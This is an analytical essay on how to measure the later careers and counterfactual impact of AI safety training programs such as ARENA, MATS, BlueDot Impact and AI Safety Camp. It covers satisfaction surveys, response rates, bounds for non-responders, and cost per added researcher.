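# Measuring what alumni of AI safety training programs do in the years after

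## The programs and what their satisfaction scores can show

AI safety training programs are courses and fellowships that prepare people to work on reducing the risks of advanced AI as researchers, engineers or policy specialists. Philanthropic grants pay for much of this training. Funders hope it leads to later work that would not have happened otherwise, but the easiest number for a program to report is how much its participants liked it.

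Most of the examples here come from four programs, which take people at different points in their careers. BlueDot Impact teaches short online courses for students and working professionals who are new to the field. Participants read set material, usually over several weeks, and discuss it in small groups with a facilitator. BlueDot admits far more people than the other three programs and aims to help them find out whether the field suits them and what to apply for next. AI Safety Camp is a part-time online program of about three months in which small teams each carry out a project proposed by a research lead. It suits people who know the basics and want to try research alongside a job or degree. The leads choose their own team members, so some projects are harder to get into than others.

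ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, brings about thirty people to London for five weeks of machine-learning engineering, with an optional refresher in the first week. Applicants must already program well and pass a coding test and an interview. The program aims to prepare them for a technical job in AI safety or a place on a research fellowship. In 2026, ARENA 8.0 received 571 applications, and 27 people started. Its report lists both 30 and 35 offers, but only 35 is consistent with 27 people starting and eight being unable to come. MATS is a full-time research fellowship of ten to twelve weeks that aims to prepare fellows for research careers. Each fellow works under an established safety researcher. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the program's selection data, gives 2026 figures of about 2,200 applicants and about 120 fellows a cohort.

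Suppose twenty people finish a course and rate it 9 out of 10 on average on the last day, which is the satisfaction score. A year later the program writes to all twenty and sixteen reply, a response rate of 80 percent. Twelve of the sixteen now spend at least half their working week on AI safety, so the retention rate among those who replied, under that definition and at that date, is 75 percent. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people if the course had never run. Nobody can observe it, but suppose nine of the twelve would have entered the field anyway. The course then accounts for three careers. The other nine are a selection effect, a good outcome that comes from whom the program admitted rather than what it did for them. The satisfaction score would be 9 out of 10 whether the course had caused all twelve careers or none.

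### ARENA's surveys on the first and last day

ARENA has published a detailed report after each iteration from 4.0 to 8.0. Its participants now fill in one survey before the first day and another on the last day, and the two cover the same topics so that ARENA can compare the answers. Most questions ask for a rating out of 10. On the skill questions, 1 means a complete beginner and 10 a complete expert. Staff sort the answers to open questions by theme and count how often each theme appears. Participants also fill in a two-minute form at the end of each day, which helps staff decide, for example, who should program together.

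ARENA 5.0 ran in April and May 2025 with 28 participants, who rated their enjoyment at 9.3. Their self-rated skill rose in every subject, from 3.4 to 6.1 in mechanistic interpretability (working out what a neural network computes internally), from 3.2 to 6.4 in reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), and from 3.9 to 7.5 in evaluations of language models. Ratings on concrete tasks rose more. For example, confidence in designing an evaluation went from 4.2 to 9.0.

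Participants also estimated how long they would have needed to reach the same level on their own. The average was 9.3 weeks for four weeks of content: 2.2 for the fundamentals, 3.1 for interpretability, 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for evaluations. Evaluations therefore had the shortest estimated learning time without ARENA, even though it had the largest self-rated skill gain. A director who looked only at skill gains would have expanded the week that, by participants' own estimates, saved them the least time.

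The estimate in weeks has a weakness too, because it assumes that the person would have done the work without the course. One ARENA 8.0 participant told ARENA that the main benefit was not so much speed as that the course "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Such a person might otherwise not have studied at all, in which case the estimate understates the course's effect. It overstates the effect for someone who would have joined a similar program a month later.

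At the end of ARENA 5.0, eight participants had confirmed offers of full-time technical safety work, mainly as research scientists or doctoral students, to start or continue within four months. Most of them already had those offers when the course began and had come to get better at the work. The eight are therefore not placements, and ARENA deserves credit for explaining this, since readers could take "8 of 28 had offers" on its own to mean that they were.

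ARENA asked the same questions about enjoyment, and about confidence that AI safety is the right field, in ARENA 4.0, ARENA 6.0 and ARENA 7.0, which makes a series of five cohorts over two years.

| Iteration | Participants | Enjoyment (out of 10) | Career confidence, before and after | Confirmed full-time posts at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (autumn 2024) | 33 | 9.1 | 7.7 to 8.2 | 4 |
| 5.0 (spring 2025) | 28 | 9.3 | 7.9 to 8.4 | 8, most held beforehand |
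| 6.0 (autumn 2025) | 27 | 8.9 | 7.7 to 8.4 | 4 |
| 7.0 (winter 2026) | 29 | 9.7 | 8.3 to 8.7 | none reported |
| 8.0 (summer 2026) | 26 | 8.8 | 7.4 to 8.7 | 6, all held beforehand |

The cohort with the highest enjoyment score reported no confirmed posts, only four people partway through hiring. Career confidence rose least in that cohort and most in the one with the lowest enjoyment score. These comparisons are weak evidence, partly because the 8.0 cohort started with the lowest confidence, and so had the most room to rise, and included many academics from outside the field. The cohorts are also small. In a group of 28, one participant who gives a 4 instead of a 9 lowers the average by nearly 0.2, which is about the difference between the scores for the 4.0 and 5.0 cohorts. Scores are best taken from each cohort's own report, since later reports can contain errors. In its report on 7.0,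 ARENA gives the enjoyment score for 6.0 as 8.7, but that was the score for teaching, and the enjoyment score was 8.9.

All of these results cover only the period up to the last day of the course. A search found no ARENA follow-up conducted a year or more after any of its courses. In its call for applicants to 7.0, ARENA (2025) named places where alumni had gone, including MATS, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, but gave no counts. The other three programs have at least some later evidence. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports a survey of MATS alumni, Holton and Yagudin assessed AI Safety Camp at its organizers' request, and BlueDot has estimated how many of its alumni work in the field. ARENA could also follow up with its alumni, since the 4.0 cohort finished more than two years ago.

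### Whether such feedback means anything

End-of-course feedback can help programs fix problems quickly. Participants in ARENA 4.0 complained about maintenance problems, long journeys to the office and getting only a month's notice before the start. For 5.0, ARENA raised its housing budget, visited every property and gave people six weeks' notice. Participants in 8.0 complained about bedrooms without air conditioning during a heatwave and a 40-minute commute, and roughly ten of the 26 criticized the morning lectures, mostly for their pace. A questionnaire sent a year later would reveal little of this, and too late to help the next cohort.

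Nearly all participants also answer the surveys, because they are still in the building and staff expect them to. All 26 people who finished ARENA 8.0 completed both surveys. One other person left partway through, and people who leave may well have liked the course less than those who stay. When ARENA used a separate feedback form for the evaluations week of 4.0, only 12 of 33 people returned it.

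Before-and-after questions improve on enjoyment ratings because they compare each participant's later answers with their own earlier ones. A person who gives 9s to everything inflates an enjoyment score but shows no gain in skill. The questions about single tasks, such as building a particular kind of reinforcement-learning agent, also give participants something specific to judge themselves against.

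These questions still measure confidence, which is a poor guide to a beginner's skill. Some participants in ARENA 6.0 said they had rated themselves too highly at the start because they didn't yet know how much there was to learn, so the recorded gain understated the real one. From 7.0 onward, ARENA asked participants on the last day how accurate their first ratings had been. In 7.0, roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated, underestimated or correctly judged their skills. In 8.0, most thought they had been about right, a sizeable minority thought they had underestimated themselves, and two thought they had overestimated. These errors may partly cancel out, but ARENA reports no skill test that would show whether they do. It already gives applicants a coding test, and could also give participants a short exercise on the taught material on the first and last days. This would take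 them a few hours and would be more useful than any refinement of the rating scale.

Participants also have some reason to rate a program generously, because they have just spent five weeks as its guests and may want a reference from it. ARENA reports that the youngest and oldest participants in ARENA 6.0 both rated their enjoyment highly, so staff could evidently connect some answers with individuals. How much this generosity raises the scores is unknown.

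Research on workplace training has directly tested whether people who enjoy a course also learn more or perform better at work. Much of it uses a scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick set out around 1960, which sorts evidence about a course into four levels: trainees' reactions, what they learned, how they behave on the job, and results for the organization. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) pooled 111 correlations from 34 studies and split reactions into enjoyment and perceived usefulness. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation.) Enjoyment correlated at .02 with knowledge tests taken straight after training and at .07 with later job performance, while perceived usefulness correlated at .26 and .18.

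These correlations are small. A correlation of .18 accounts for about 3 percent of the differences in performance between people, and the figure rests on only three correlations. But the knowledge tests, which one might expect to predict job performance much better, correlated with it at just .11. Alliger and colleagues suggest that trainees who judge a course's usefulness are also considering the job they will go back to and whether it will let them use what they have learned. If so, the finding applies less well to ARENA, where most participants have no safety job to go back to and can only guess what one would demand. Still, the explanation gives a reason to prefer ARENA's question about being in a stronger position to work in technical AI safety (8.9 in 5.0, 8.6 in 8.0) to its question about enjoyment, and to report the two separately. It is also a reason to repeat the usefulness question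 some months later, when people have had a chance to find out. Arthur et al. (2003) likewise see very little reason to think that liking a course indicates learning or job performance, but they cite the 1997 version of the same meta-analysis, so their view adds little independent evidence.

Another kind of evidence comes from large university courses taught in parallel sections, with different instructors but the same final exam. If students learn more from teachers they rate highly, the better-rated sections should score higher on the exam. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, gathered 97 studies of such courses. An influential 1981 review had put the correlation between ratings and exam results at .43. Uttl and colleagues found .23, and noticed that the high values came from studies with only a handful of sections. Small studies need a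 large correlation to reach statistical significance, and journals prefer significant results, so the published small studies overstate the relation. Correcting for this lowered the figure to .12. In the 34 studies that also took account of students' prior knowledge or ability, the corrected figure was −.06, with a margin of error that includes zero.

A satisfaction score of 4 out of 10 would surely mean something, since the correlation of .12 is above zero and instructors who teach the same syllabus differ less than a good program and a dreadful one. But ARENA's published scores are between 8.8 and 9.7, and there is no good evidence that a higher score within that range goes with more learning. Self-rated skill also needs checking. Uttl and colleagues cite experiments by Justin Kruger and David Dunning in which the weakest Cornell University students believed their work deserved a B or better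 when it had earned Ds and Fs.

Organizers can use satisfaction scores, read together with the comments, to decide where participants sleep, how fast the lectures go, which teaching assistants to invite back and which exercises to rewrite. A drop like ARENA's from 9.7 to 8.8 justifies asking what went wrong, and the heat, the commute and a crowded office may have contributed. Enjoyment also affects whether alumni recommend the course, and so how easily organizers can fill the next one. But a funder deciding whether to renew a grant, or which of two programs to expand, should give the score almost no weight. Two readers who commented on the 4.0 report asked about things it left out. One asked what the program had cost. The other, citing a public grant of £245,895, asked how four participants had found jobs so quickly and what would have happened without ARENA. Answering the second reader requires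 a record of what participants did afterward and an estimate of what they would have done anyway.

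## How to follow up alumni a year or more later

Before contacting alumni, staff decide which people to count, how long after the program to look, and what work qualifies. These decisions heavily affect the result. The MATS survey that utilistrutil reported is a useful example because it gives enough detail to check. In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran between the winter of 2021–22 and the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people answered, a response rate of 46 percent, and 78 percent of them worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. That figure combines 49 percent who had jobs or internships with 29 percent who did research independently.

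### The cohort and the date

Staff should start the count from a fixed list of names, and they have to decide whether to include people who did not finish. At ARENA 8.0, 26 of the 35 people with offers finished. If ten of the finishers worked in AI safety a year later and nobody else did, the retention rate would be 38 percent among finishers but 29 percent among everyone with an offer.

The rate among everyone admitted is the safer main figure, and a later comparison with rejected applicants will need it. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course impact* uses all 342 people offered a place as the denominator. The rate among finishers can go beside the main figure. It suits a question about the teaching, because finishers received the whole program, but a program can raise it by losing the participants who were least likely to stay in the field.

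A fixed list of whom to count, with a closing date for answers, would have prevented an error in the figure that many readers of the MATS report care about most. MATS first stated that 7 percent of respondents worked on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful) and listed five such people. Two of the five had not completed a program in the period the survey covered, and two more had first answered in September 2024, too late for the statistics. MATS therefore corrected the figure to one person out of 72, or 1.4 percent. Adding the two late answers would give 3 of 74, or 4.1 percent, but MATS pointed out that this would be misleading because it would still leave out several other alumni who had answered late.

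Staff should measure the time since the program from each person's own last day. Some MATS respondents had finished less than a year before the survey and others about two years before, so the 78 percent figure is neither a one-year nor a two-year rate. Surveying everybody on the same day saves work, and is fine if staff report each cohort separately. A year is a sensible minimum because people need time to apply for jobs, doctoral programs mostly start in the autumn, and short research grants run out. A second follow-up at two years shows who stayed in the field.

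Following up alumni before a year has passed can be useful, but the results need careful labeling. For example, MATS followed up the 36 fellows who continued their research in an extension after the main program, from April to July 2024. About five months after the extension ended, 61 percent were working full-time on AI safety, 22 percent were doing some safety-related work, and 17 percent had no job.

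The fall from 78 percent to 61 percent doesn't show that outcomes got worse, because the earlier figure did not depend on full-time work. Adding the people who did some safety work brings the later figure to 83 percent. Five months is also an awkward time to measure employment, because it can soon change. MATS considers it reasonable for people to need time for applications, though it was still concerned to find alumni without work at that point. Some of them may have found jobs by the following summer, but other positions could as easily have ended. A third of those who answered were doing independent research, and most of the fellows who had considered that path told MATS that they worried about its stability.

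The extension cohort had also passed a second round of selection. Fellows needed an endorsement from their mentor, outside funding and a research plan that MATS's reviewers rated highly, and 36 of the 50 who applied got in. They would probably do better than MATS alumni in general. One passage of the report also dates the follow-up to three months after the program instead of five, a difference that matters when people are still looking for work.

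### Defining AI safety work before looking

Independent researchers are the largest borderline group in the MATS survey. Without them, the share of respondents in the field drops from 78 to 49 percent. Many hold grants and publish, so leaving them out would miss real work, but anyone between jobs can call themselves an independent researcher. One MATS respondent had applied for AI safety positions for years and found short-term grants too stressful to continue. A workable rule is to count independent researchers who have funding for the work or have published some of it in the past six months, and to report this group separately.

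Alumni's descriptions of their work include several other hard cases. One was a postdoctoral researcher on other subjects who thought about alignment in spare time. Another had returned to a doctorate at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project. A third was working on an AI Safety Camp project, and so was both a graduate of one program and a current participant in another. A definition should give a clear answer for each. One that required "at least half of working hours on research, policy or support work whose main purpose is to reduce risks from advanced AI" would exclude the postdoctoral researcher, include the doctoral student if the thesis project went ahead, and include the AI Safety Camp participant only if the camp project took up at least half of their working hours.

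Letting alumni choose their own category does not solve the problem. utilistrutil lists two people who chose "working/interning on AI capabilities". One was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which runs the first and largest stage of training the company's models, and the other was working on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator. Most people would put the second in safety. Some alumni on the safety teams of large AI companies ticked both boxes. It is better to ask alumni for their employer, job title, weekly hours and a sentence about their work, and have staff apply the rule.

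Staff should write the rule for classifying alumni before they see any answers, because they usually work for the program and could decide close calls in its favor. ML4Good, which runs short AI safety bootcamps, chose its outcome measures before sending the alumni survey behind its 2026 impact assessment. As a further quick check, two people can classify the same thirty alumni separately. If they disagree about six, the rule is too vague, and they can fix it before classifying the rest.

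### Surveys and public-profile tracing

A survey can collect information that public profiles don't contain, such as how many hours someone spends on safety, whether their grant is about to end, whether they are looking for work, and what they believe the program caused. A program can also use the answers to decide what to do next. In the 2024 survey, 46 percent of MATS alumni said they would benefit from more connections to research collaborators, and 39 percent from job recommendations. MATS had held a career fair in each of the past four programs but concluded that it could do more.

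Asking about plans at the end of a program makes the later answers more useful. When the 2024 extension ended, MATS asked fellows where they hoped to go, and five months later it compared their answers with what they were doing. Most had wanted something other than what they ended up doing, which tracing alone would not have shown. One person who planned to found an organization had done so, and two had entered or continued a doctorate as they intended. Joining a frontier lab (a company building the most advanced AI models) was a common aim, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to do so and succeeded. One person did join such a lab, but not to work on safety.

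Public-profile tracing uses LinkedIn, personal sites and publications to find out what alumni do, so it does not depend on alumni replying. Christopher Clay used it for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, a post probably from the winter of 2025–26. Clay collected 647 profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, the governance fellowship GovAI and the Cambridge program ERA, and estimated that around 80 percent were working in AI safety.

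Clay acknowledges that this estimate is rough. It came from a quick summer project in which AI tools extracted the data and Clay judged who counted. In reply to comments, Clay said there had been no formal definition of working in AI safety, and estimated that 4.5 percent, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. If the 80 percent includes them, leaving them out would lower it to about 75 percent. A follow-up should report them separately either way, because some funders regard such jobs as harmful and others regard them as useful experience.

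The dataset also covers only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview with MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd, puts the number of MATS alumni at about 446. Clay had 218 MATS profiles, or roughly half that number. People who have left the field have less reason to list a safety fellowship, so the missing alumni are probably less likely to work in AI safety. If 80 percent of the visible half of a program's alumni work in AI safety and 40 percent of the rest do, the true rate is 60 percent. The profiles also include current fellows, who would push the rate up if Clay counted them as working in the field.

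Clay also found that 11 percent of the people in the dataset, and 20 percent of those from ERA, had gone on to another fellowship. An evaluator has to decide whether to count another fellowship as a job in the field or as more preparation for one. Altogether, 139 people, or 21.5 percent, had done at least one other fellowship before or after. A funder who adds up the successes each program reports will count some of these people twice.

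A program can trace its alumni far better than Clay could, because it has the full list of names and can look for people who never mention the course. But profiles go out of date, a title such as "research scientist" at a large AI company does not show whether the work concerns safety, and an unfunded independent researcher can look the same as a funded one. The best arrangement is to trace everyone and use the survey to correct what the profiles get wrong. When a reader asked for more detail on MATS alumni at the large AI companies, MATS replied that its survey data were incomplete but the information was usually public, and that it was looking up every alumnus separately.

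A program with thousands of alumni can't practically trace everyone, but a random sample works almost as well. If staff picked 200 alumni at random from a list of 10,000 and found out what each one was doing, their estimate would be within about six percentage points of a true rate of 25 percent in 95 of 100 such samples. A funder would learn more from such a sample than from 2,000 replies from whoever chose to answer.

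### People who do not answer

To raise the response rate, staff should ask at admission for a LinkedIn profile, permission to get in touch later, and a personal email address, since university addresses expire. Before participants attend, ML4Good asks them to commit to completing its later surveys. At follow-up, a short questionnaire, a message from someone the alumnus knows, two or three reminders and a small payment all help. The last reminder can ask only for the person's current job, because that answer matters most.

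Some alumni still won't reply, and any estimate of retention has to account for them. If they differ from those who reply, the survey results will have non-response bias. Let *r* be the response rate, and let *p* and *q* be the shares of respondents and non-respondents who work in the field. The true retention rate is *rp* + (1 − *r*)*q*. The survey measures *r* and *p*, but *q* is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1.

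MATS received 72 replies, a response rate of 46 percent, so those four programs had about 157 alumni. Of the respondents, 56 worked on alignment, 35 in jobs or internships and 21 independently. The true share in the field is between 36 percent (56 of 157), if none of the 85 non-responders worked in it, and 90 percent (141 of 157), if all of them did. If non-responders were half as likely as respondents to be in the field, about 33 of them would be, bringing the share to 57 percent. The same calculation works for the narrower definition and for the 2024 extension, where only 18 of the 36 fellows answered and 11 of those worked full-time on safety.

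| Group and definition | Share of respondents | If no non-responder is in the field | If non-responders are half as likely | If every non-responder is in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four MATS programs, including independent research | 78% | 36% | 57% | 90% |
| First four MATS programs, jobs and internships only | 49% | 22% | 35% | 76% |
| MATS 2024 extension, full-time safety work | 61% | 31% | 46% | 81% |

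The gap between the lowest and highest possible retention rates equals the share of alumni who did not answer, whatever the respondents said. For the first four MATS programs, the gap is 54 percentage points. To narrow it to ten points without guessing what the missing alumni are doing, a program needs to account for at least 90 percent of its alumni.

The extremes are unlikely. *q* could be lower than *p*, because people who have left AI safety may feel that the survey no longer concerns them, and people who had a bad time may not want to help. But people busy with demanding safety jobs may ignore the email too. A later figure from MATS suggests that non-responders may not have been very different from respondents. While recruiting for its ninth program, MATS stated that 80 percent of alumni who graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. If that rate also held for the 157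 alumni of the first four programs in 2024, about 70 of the 85 non-responders would have been in the field, a slightly higher rate than among respondents. The comparison is loose, since the newer figure covers more cohorts and a later date and includes security work, but it is still a reason to treat the 57 percent as an illustration rather than a best guess.

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* (Holton and Yagudin) shows how little a survey with a very low response rate can establish. Of the 24 people who answered, four (16.7 percent) counted as new AI safety researchers. If none of the camp's other participants qualified, the rate was four out of 249, or 1.6 percent. Arb Research published both figures, even though the lower one was unflattering to its client.

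Tracing non-responders is the best remedy, because it replaces assumptions about *q* with facts. At 15 minutes per person, looking up MATS's 85 non-responders would take about three working days. If staff found out what only 60 of them were doing, the unknown group would shrink to 25, and the gap between the lowest and highest possible rates would fall from 54 points to 16. People who answered only after several reminders give weaker evidence about non-responders. If they are in the field less often than those who answered at once, the people who never answered probably are too.

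### What to publish

A report should give the number of people behind every percentage, along with the response rate, the dates and the definition used. For example, MATS could report that 72 of about 157 alumni of its first four programs answered in early and mid-2024. Of those 72, 35 had jobs or internships in alignment, 21 did independent research and 16 did something else. The situation of the other 85 is unknown. Readers could then leave out the independent researchers or make their own assumption about the 85. MATS deserves credit for publishing its response rate, since a 2026 audit of 17 programs found only two that did.

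Counts matter most when a percentage describes only a subgroup of respondents. MATS reported that 54 percent of respondents had got past the first round of a job application, and that 64 percent of those who gave further details had accepted an offer. A reader could wrongly conclude that 64 percent of MATS alumni found jobs this way. About 39 respondents got past the first round, so at most 25 accepted an offer, or 35 percent of all respondents.

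BlueDot Impact gives much less detail. Its home page states that 25 percent of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course", but doesn't explain what makes a role impactful, how many graduates the figure covers, or how BlueDot found out. BlueDot teaches biosecurity as well as AI safety, and it gives people grants to change careers or start projects, so the figure might include jobs in pandemic preparedness or a few months on one of BlueDot's own grants.

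On its home page, BlueDot also mentions more than 10,000 alumni and says that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. A quarter of those alumni would be more than 2,500 people, a very large part of the field as BlueDot describes it. More likely, the 25 percent refers to recent or selected courses, or to a much wider range of jobs than AI safety. BlueDot could clear this up with a short explanation. Until it does, a funder cannot compare the 25 percent with MATS's 80 percent, even as a rough ranking, because the two programs admit very different people and may be counting different things.

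The newer MATS figure needs the same supporting detail, which would fit naturally in the updated impact analysis that MATS has said it is preparing. ML4Good's 2026 assessment includes more of what a reader needs, including the response rate for its alumni survey, an attempt to extrapolate to non-responders, and the limits of its method, set out beside the main result. It also gives a cost per outcome that includes all of the program's costs. Programs should calculate that cost twice, assuming first that no non-responders work in AI safety and then that all of them do, because uncertainty about retention makes the cost per outcome uncertain too. For the first four MATS programs, the cost per alumnus in the field would be two and a half times as high under the first assumption as under the second.

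## What the share still in the field leaves out

Even a program that tracks all its alumni will count people who would have entered AI safety without it. BlueDot Impact's 2022 alignment course gives an idea of how many, because BlueDot asked applicants about their work and career plans before the course and could compare their answers with what they were doing two years later.

### BlueDot's before-and-after count

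BlueDot offered places to 342 of 450 applicants. Judging by their application forms, CVs and LinkedIn profiles, 18 of the 342 already worked in AI safety. In 2024 BlueDot surveyed the alumni, searched their profiles, websites and blogs, and concluded that 123 now worked on AI safety more or less full-time. That is a retention rate of 36 percent (BlueDot gives 37) and an increase of 105 from the original 18.

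When they applied, 85 of the 105 wrote that they already wanted to work in AI safety, and they had rough plans for getting there. According to BlueDot, they said in a survey that the course helped them find good roles sooner and do better in them. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no career plans. BlueDot compared those plans with what the 20 went on to do and judged that most of them would not be in the field without the course, though at the end of its post it claims this of all 20.

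The course cost roughly £440 a student, or about £150,000 for 342 people. Dividing the total by 105 gives about £1,430 per added worker. Dividing by 20 gives about £7,500, and if "most" means only 11 of the 20, the cost is nearly £13,700. A skeptical funder might still think that cheap, but the highest figure is almost ten times the lowest, entirely because of different assumptions about what these people would otherwise have done.

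The figure of 20 could be too high or too low. Someone who has made no career plans but applies for a course on AI alignment already has some interest in the subject, and might have entered the field without the course. But many people who want a career in AI safety never get one. If one in five of the 85 would have given up without the course, its estimated effect rises from 20 people to 37.

A before-and-after count also mixes the course's effect with that of everything else that happened in those two years. Students graduated, ChatGPT put AI in the news, and the field grew. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Anyone who wanted such a job in early 2022 therefore had a better chance of getting one later, with or without a course. The 105 would be about a seventh of the 700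 workers the field added, a surprisingly large share for one round of a part-time course, even allowing for different dates and definitions. The course may account for some of the 105. But it was also an obvious first step for people already heading into the field, who would be among its alumni even if it had taught them nothing.

*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) quotes a similar remark by Jamie Bernardi, who ran the course with BlueDot's Dewi Erwan. Bernardi wrote that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so its organizers will "never know the counterfactual". That overstates the problem, because the 108 applicants whom BlueDot turned away were interested too, and tracking their later careers would have removed some of the doubt.

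### How 21 new researchers became eight at AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp's organizers paid Arb Research to estimate how many researchers the camp had added to the field. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, traced 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which had all run online and had ended long enough ago for participants to have published since. Twenty-one had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterward, not counting the camp project and anything that grew from it. If the camp caused all 21 to start publishing, then 20.8 percent of participants started because of it.

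Holton and Yagudin then looked at the 21 individually and removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might well have published anyway. Eight people remained, or 7.9 percent. This step could remove an experienced machine-learning researcher who switched to safety only because of the camp, or keep a student who was about to start publishing anyway. Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that the camp attracts people with an existing interest in AI safety, who may not have needed the camp. Because they looked only for publications, they could not detect a participant who went on to run an organization or work in government.

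Their survey of all the camps gave a wider range. Of the 24 people who replied, four considered the camp pivotal in their move to alignment research, and another eight described it as a nudge in a direction they were already taking. Those four are 16.7 percent of the people who replied. If the camps were pivotal for nobody else, the share among all 249 participants is only 1.6 percent.

Holton and Yagudin trusted the 7.9 percent estimate most and were 70 percent confident that the true rate was between 5 and 10 percent. That is reasonable but a little too confident. With only eight cases in a sample of 101, chance alone produces a 70 percent range about that wide, so their range doesn't account for the possibility that any of the eight were misjudged.

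To estimate the cost per new researcher, they assumed 100 participants a year and used the organizers' proposed budgets of $60,000 to $300,000. The estimates range from $6,000, with the smallest budget and a 10 percent rate, to $60,000. In their summary they give only the middle of this range, $12,000 to $30,000. At the 1.6 percent rate, the cost would be about $37,000 to $187,000. For comparison, they calculated that a year's grant to build skills in AI safety cost about $53,000, though such grants often go to people who are further along.

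Holton and Yagudin disclosed their connections to the camp, which was Arb's client. Both of Arb's directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had attended it and had friends in its community, and Leech is also the assessment's example of a typical researcher the camp produced. Sam Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organizers could comment before publication. The directors' ties make Arb a less than ideal judge of the camp, but Holton began the work expecting to find almost nobody whose path it had changed.

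The table shows how the numbers at BlueDot and AI Safety Camp shrink as the test gets stricter.

| Group | In the field | Looser test of the program's effect | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot 2022, 342 people offered places | 123 (36%) work in it | 105 (31%) entered after applying | 20 (6%) had no such plans before |
| AI Safety Camp, 101 people traced | 48 (48%) have published on AI or AI safety | 21 (21%) first published after the camp | 8 (8%) had no earlier research experience |
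| AI Safety Camp, 24 survey respondents | 17 (71%) work in it or have side projects | 12 (50%) called the camp pivotal or a nudge | 4 (17%) called it pivotal |

Between a sixth and a quarter of the people in the field pass the stricter tests. Applying that fraction to every program would be a mistake, because the tests differ and MATS, for example, admits people who are much further into their careers. But a funder who sees only a retention rate should expect the number of careers the program caused to be several times smaller than the number of alumni still in the field.

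### What MATS alumni believe the program caused

MATS relied on self-reported attribution, meaning that it asked alumni to judge how far the program had caused an outcome. In its 2024 survey, 78 percent of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. The share who worked on alignment was also 78 percent, but the attribution figure is about publications, and the most common kind was a post on the forum LessWrong. Someone who would have written a different post, or written the same one from a different job, could truthfully give this answer.

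The figure is hard to use because it combines "possibly" with "probably." About 49 of the 72 respondents had published alignment research. If the 78 percent refers to them, about 38 people chose one of the two answers. If both answers mean a one-in-five chance that MATS caused the publication, it caused about eight of those publications. If they mean a seven-in-ten chance, it caused about 27. MATS could narrow this range by reporting the two answers separately.

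Alumni know some things that others can't easily find out, such as whether they had another offer that summer. They are worse at judging what they would have done over the next two years without the program, and gratitude may lead them to give it too much credit. Several programs can also fairly claim credit for the same outcome. One alumnus told MATS that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, would not exist without the program. AI Safety Camp's organizers list two Apollo founders among their own alumni. Both programs may have been necessary, but a funder who gives each of them full credit for Apollo is counting the same organization twice.

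The survey also found that 30 percent of alumni would have attended without a stipend, when MATS was paying $4,800 a month in summer 2023. Thomas-Walters considers this possibly the most significant finding in the MATS report. People keen enough to do research unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be presenting the results of its selection as the effect of its program.

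The same answer could mean that these alumni valued MATS highly. People who give up months of income for a program presumably expect something they can't get elsewhere, and 72 percent of alumni called the mentorship the most valuable part or a significant part of what they gained. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-director, argued in reply to Thomas-Walters that the strongest applicants would go straight into a job if they had one that was better than MATS.

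Both readings can be true of the same person, so the stipend answer is weak evidence of what they would have done without the program. It is mainly useful for deciding how much to pay. A program would learn more by asking applicants, before telling them whether they got in, what they will do if they are rejected. At that point they have no outcome to explain, and staff can later check the answers of those who were rejected.

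### Whether someone else would have taken the job

Even when an alumnus owes their job entirely to the program, the field gains little if the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. Thomas-Walters therefore counts a placement as growth only if the person would not have got there anyway and nobody equally good would have filled the role. None of the 17 programs in the audit had published any evidence on the second condition.

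Some jobs have plenty of other candidates. One organization interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) had received 670 applications for a single post. Another employer routinely found at least 20 people per round who immediately looked qualified to advance. But some posts in the field stay empty for months, and one organization found that applicants with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. If the employer would otherwise have hired nobody, an alumnus who takes the job adds a whole worker.

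Training programs can also help employers without changing who enters the field. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Employers trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague they knew, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. A fellowship gives mentors months to observe each fellow, which can save an employer time and prevent a bad hire.

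Thomas-Walters agrees that this screening is useful, and suggests asking hiring managers what they would have spent to find the same person. But the screening is worth less than a new researcher, and there may be cheaper ways to provide it. Some of the people MATS interviewed wanted four-week work trials, which could assess four or five times as many candidates but would produce less research.

Programs could get some evidence on replacement by asking employers who hire an alumnus who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the alumnus had not applied. The careers organization 80,000 Hours has come closest to this. It reported 15 headhunting placements in which the employer had not otherwise been considering the candidate. The replacement problem applies less to alumni who start organizations, because they create jobs, though they may compete with other founders for grants.

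### What a headcount hides about the alumni

A retention rate counts every alumnus in the field equally, but a few may produce most of the value. In a comment on Thomas-Walters's audit, someone who works on ML4Good's bootcamps gave a rough impression that the best three of 15 participants often have more impact than the other 12 combined. Another commenter suggested that one person in a cohort of 60 might contribute about half of the cohort's impact. Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to find a role without help, so the program may make more difference to participants near the cutoff.

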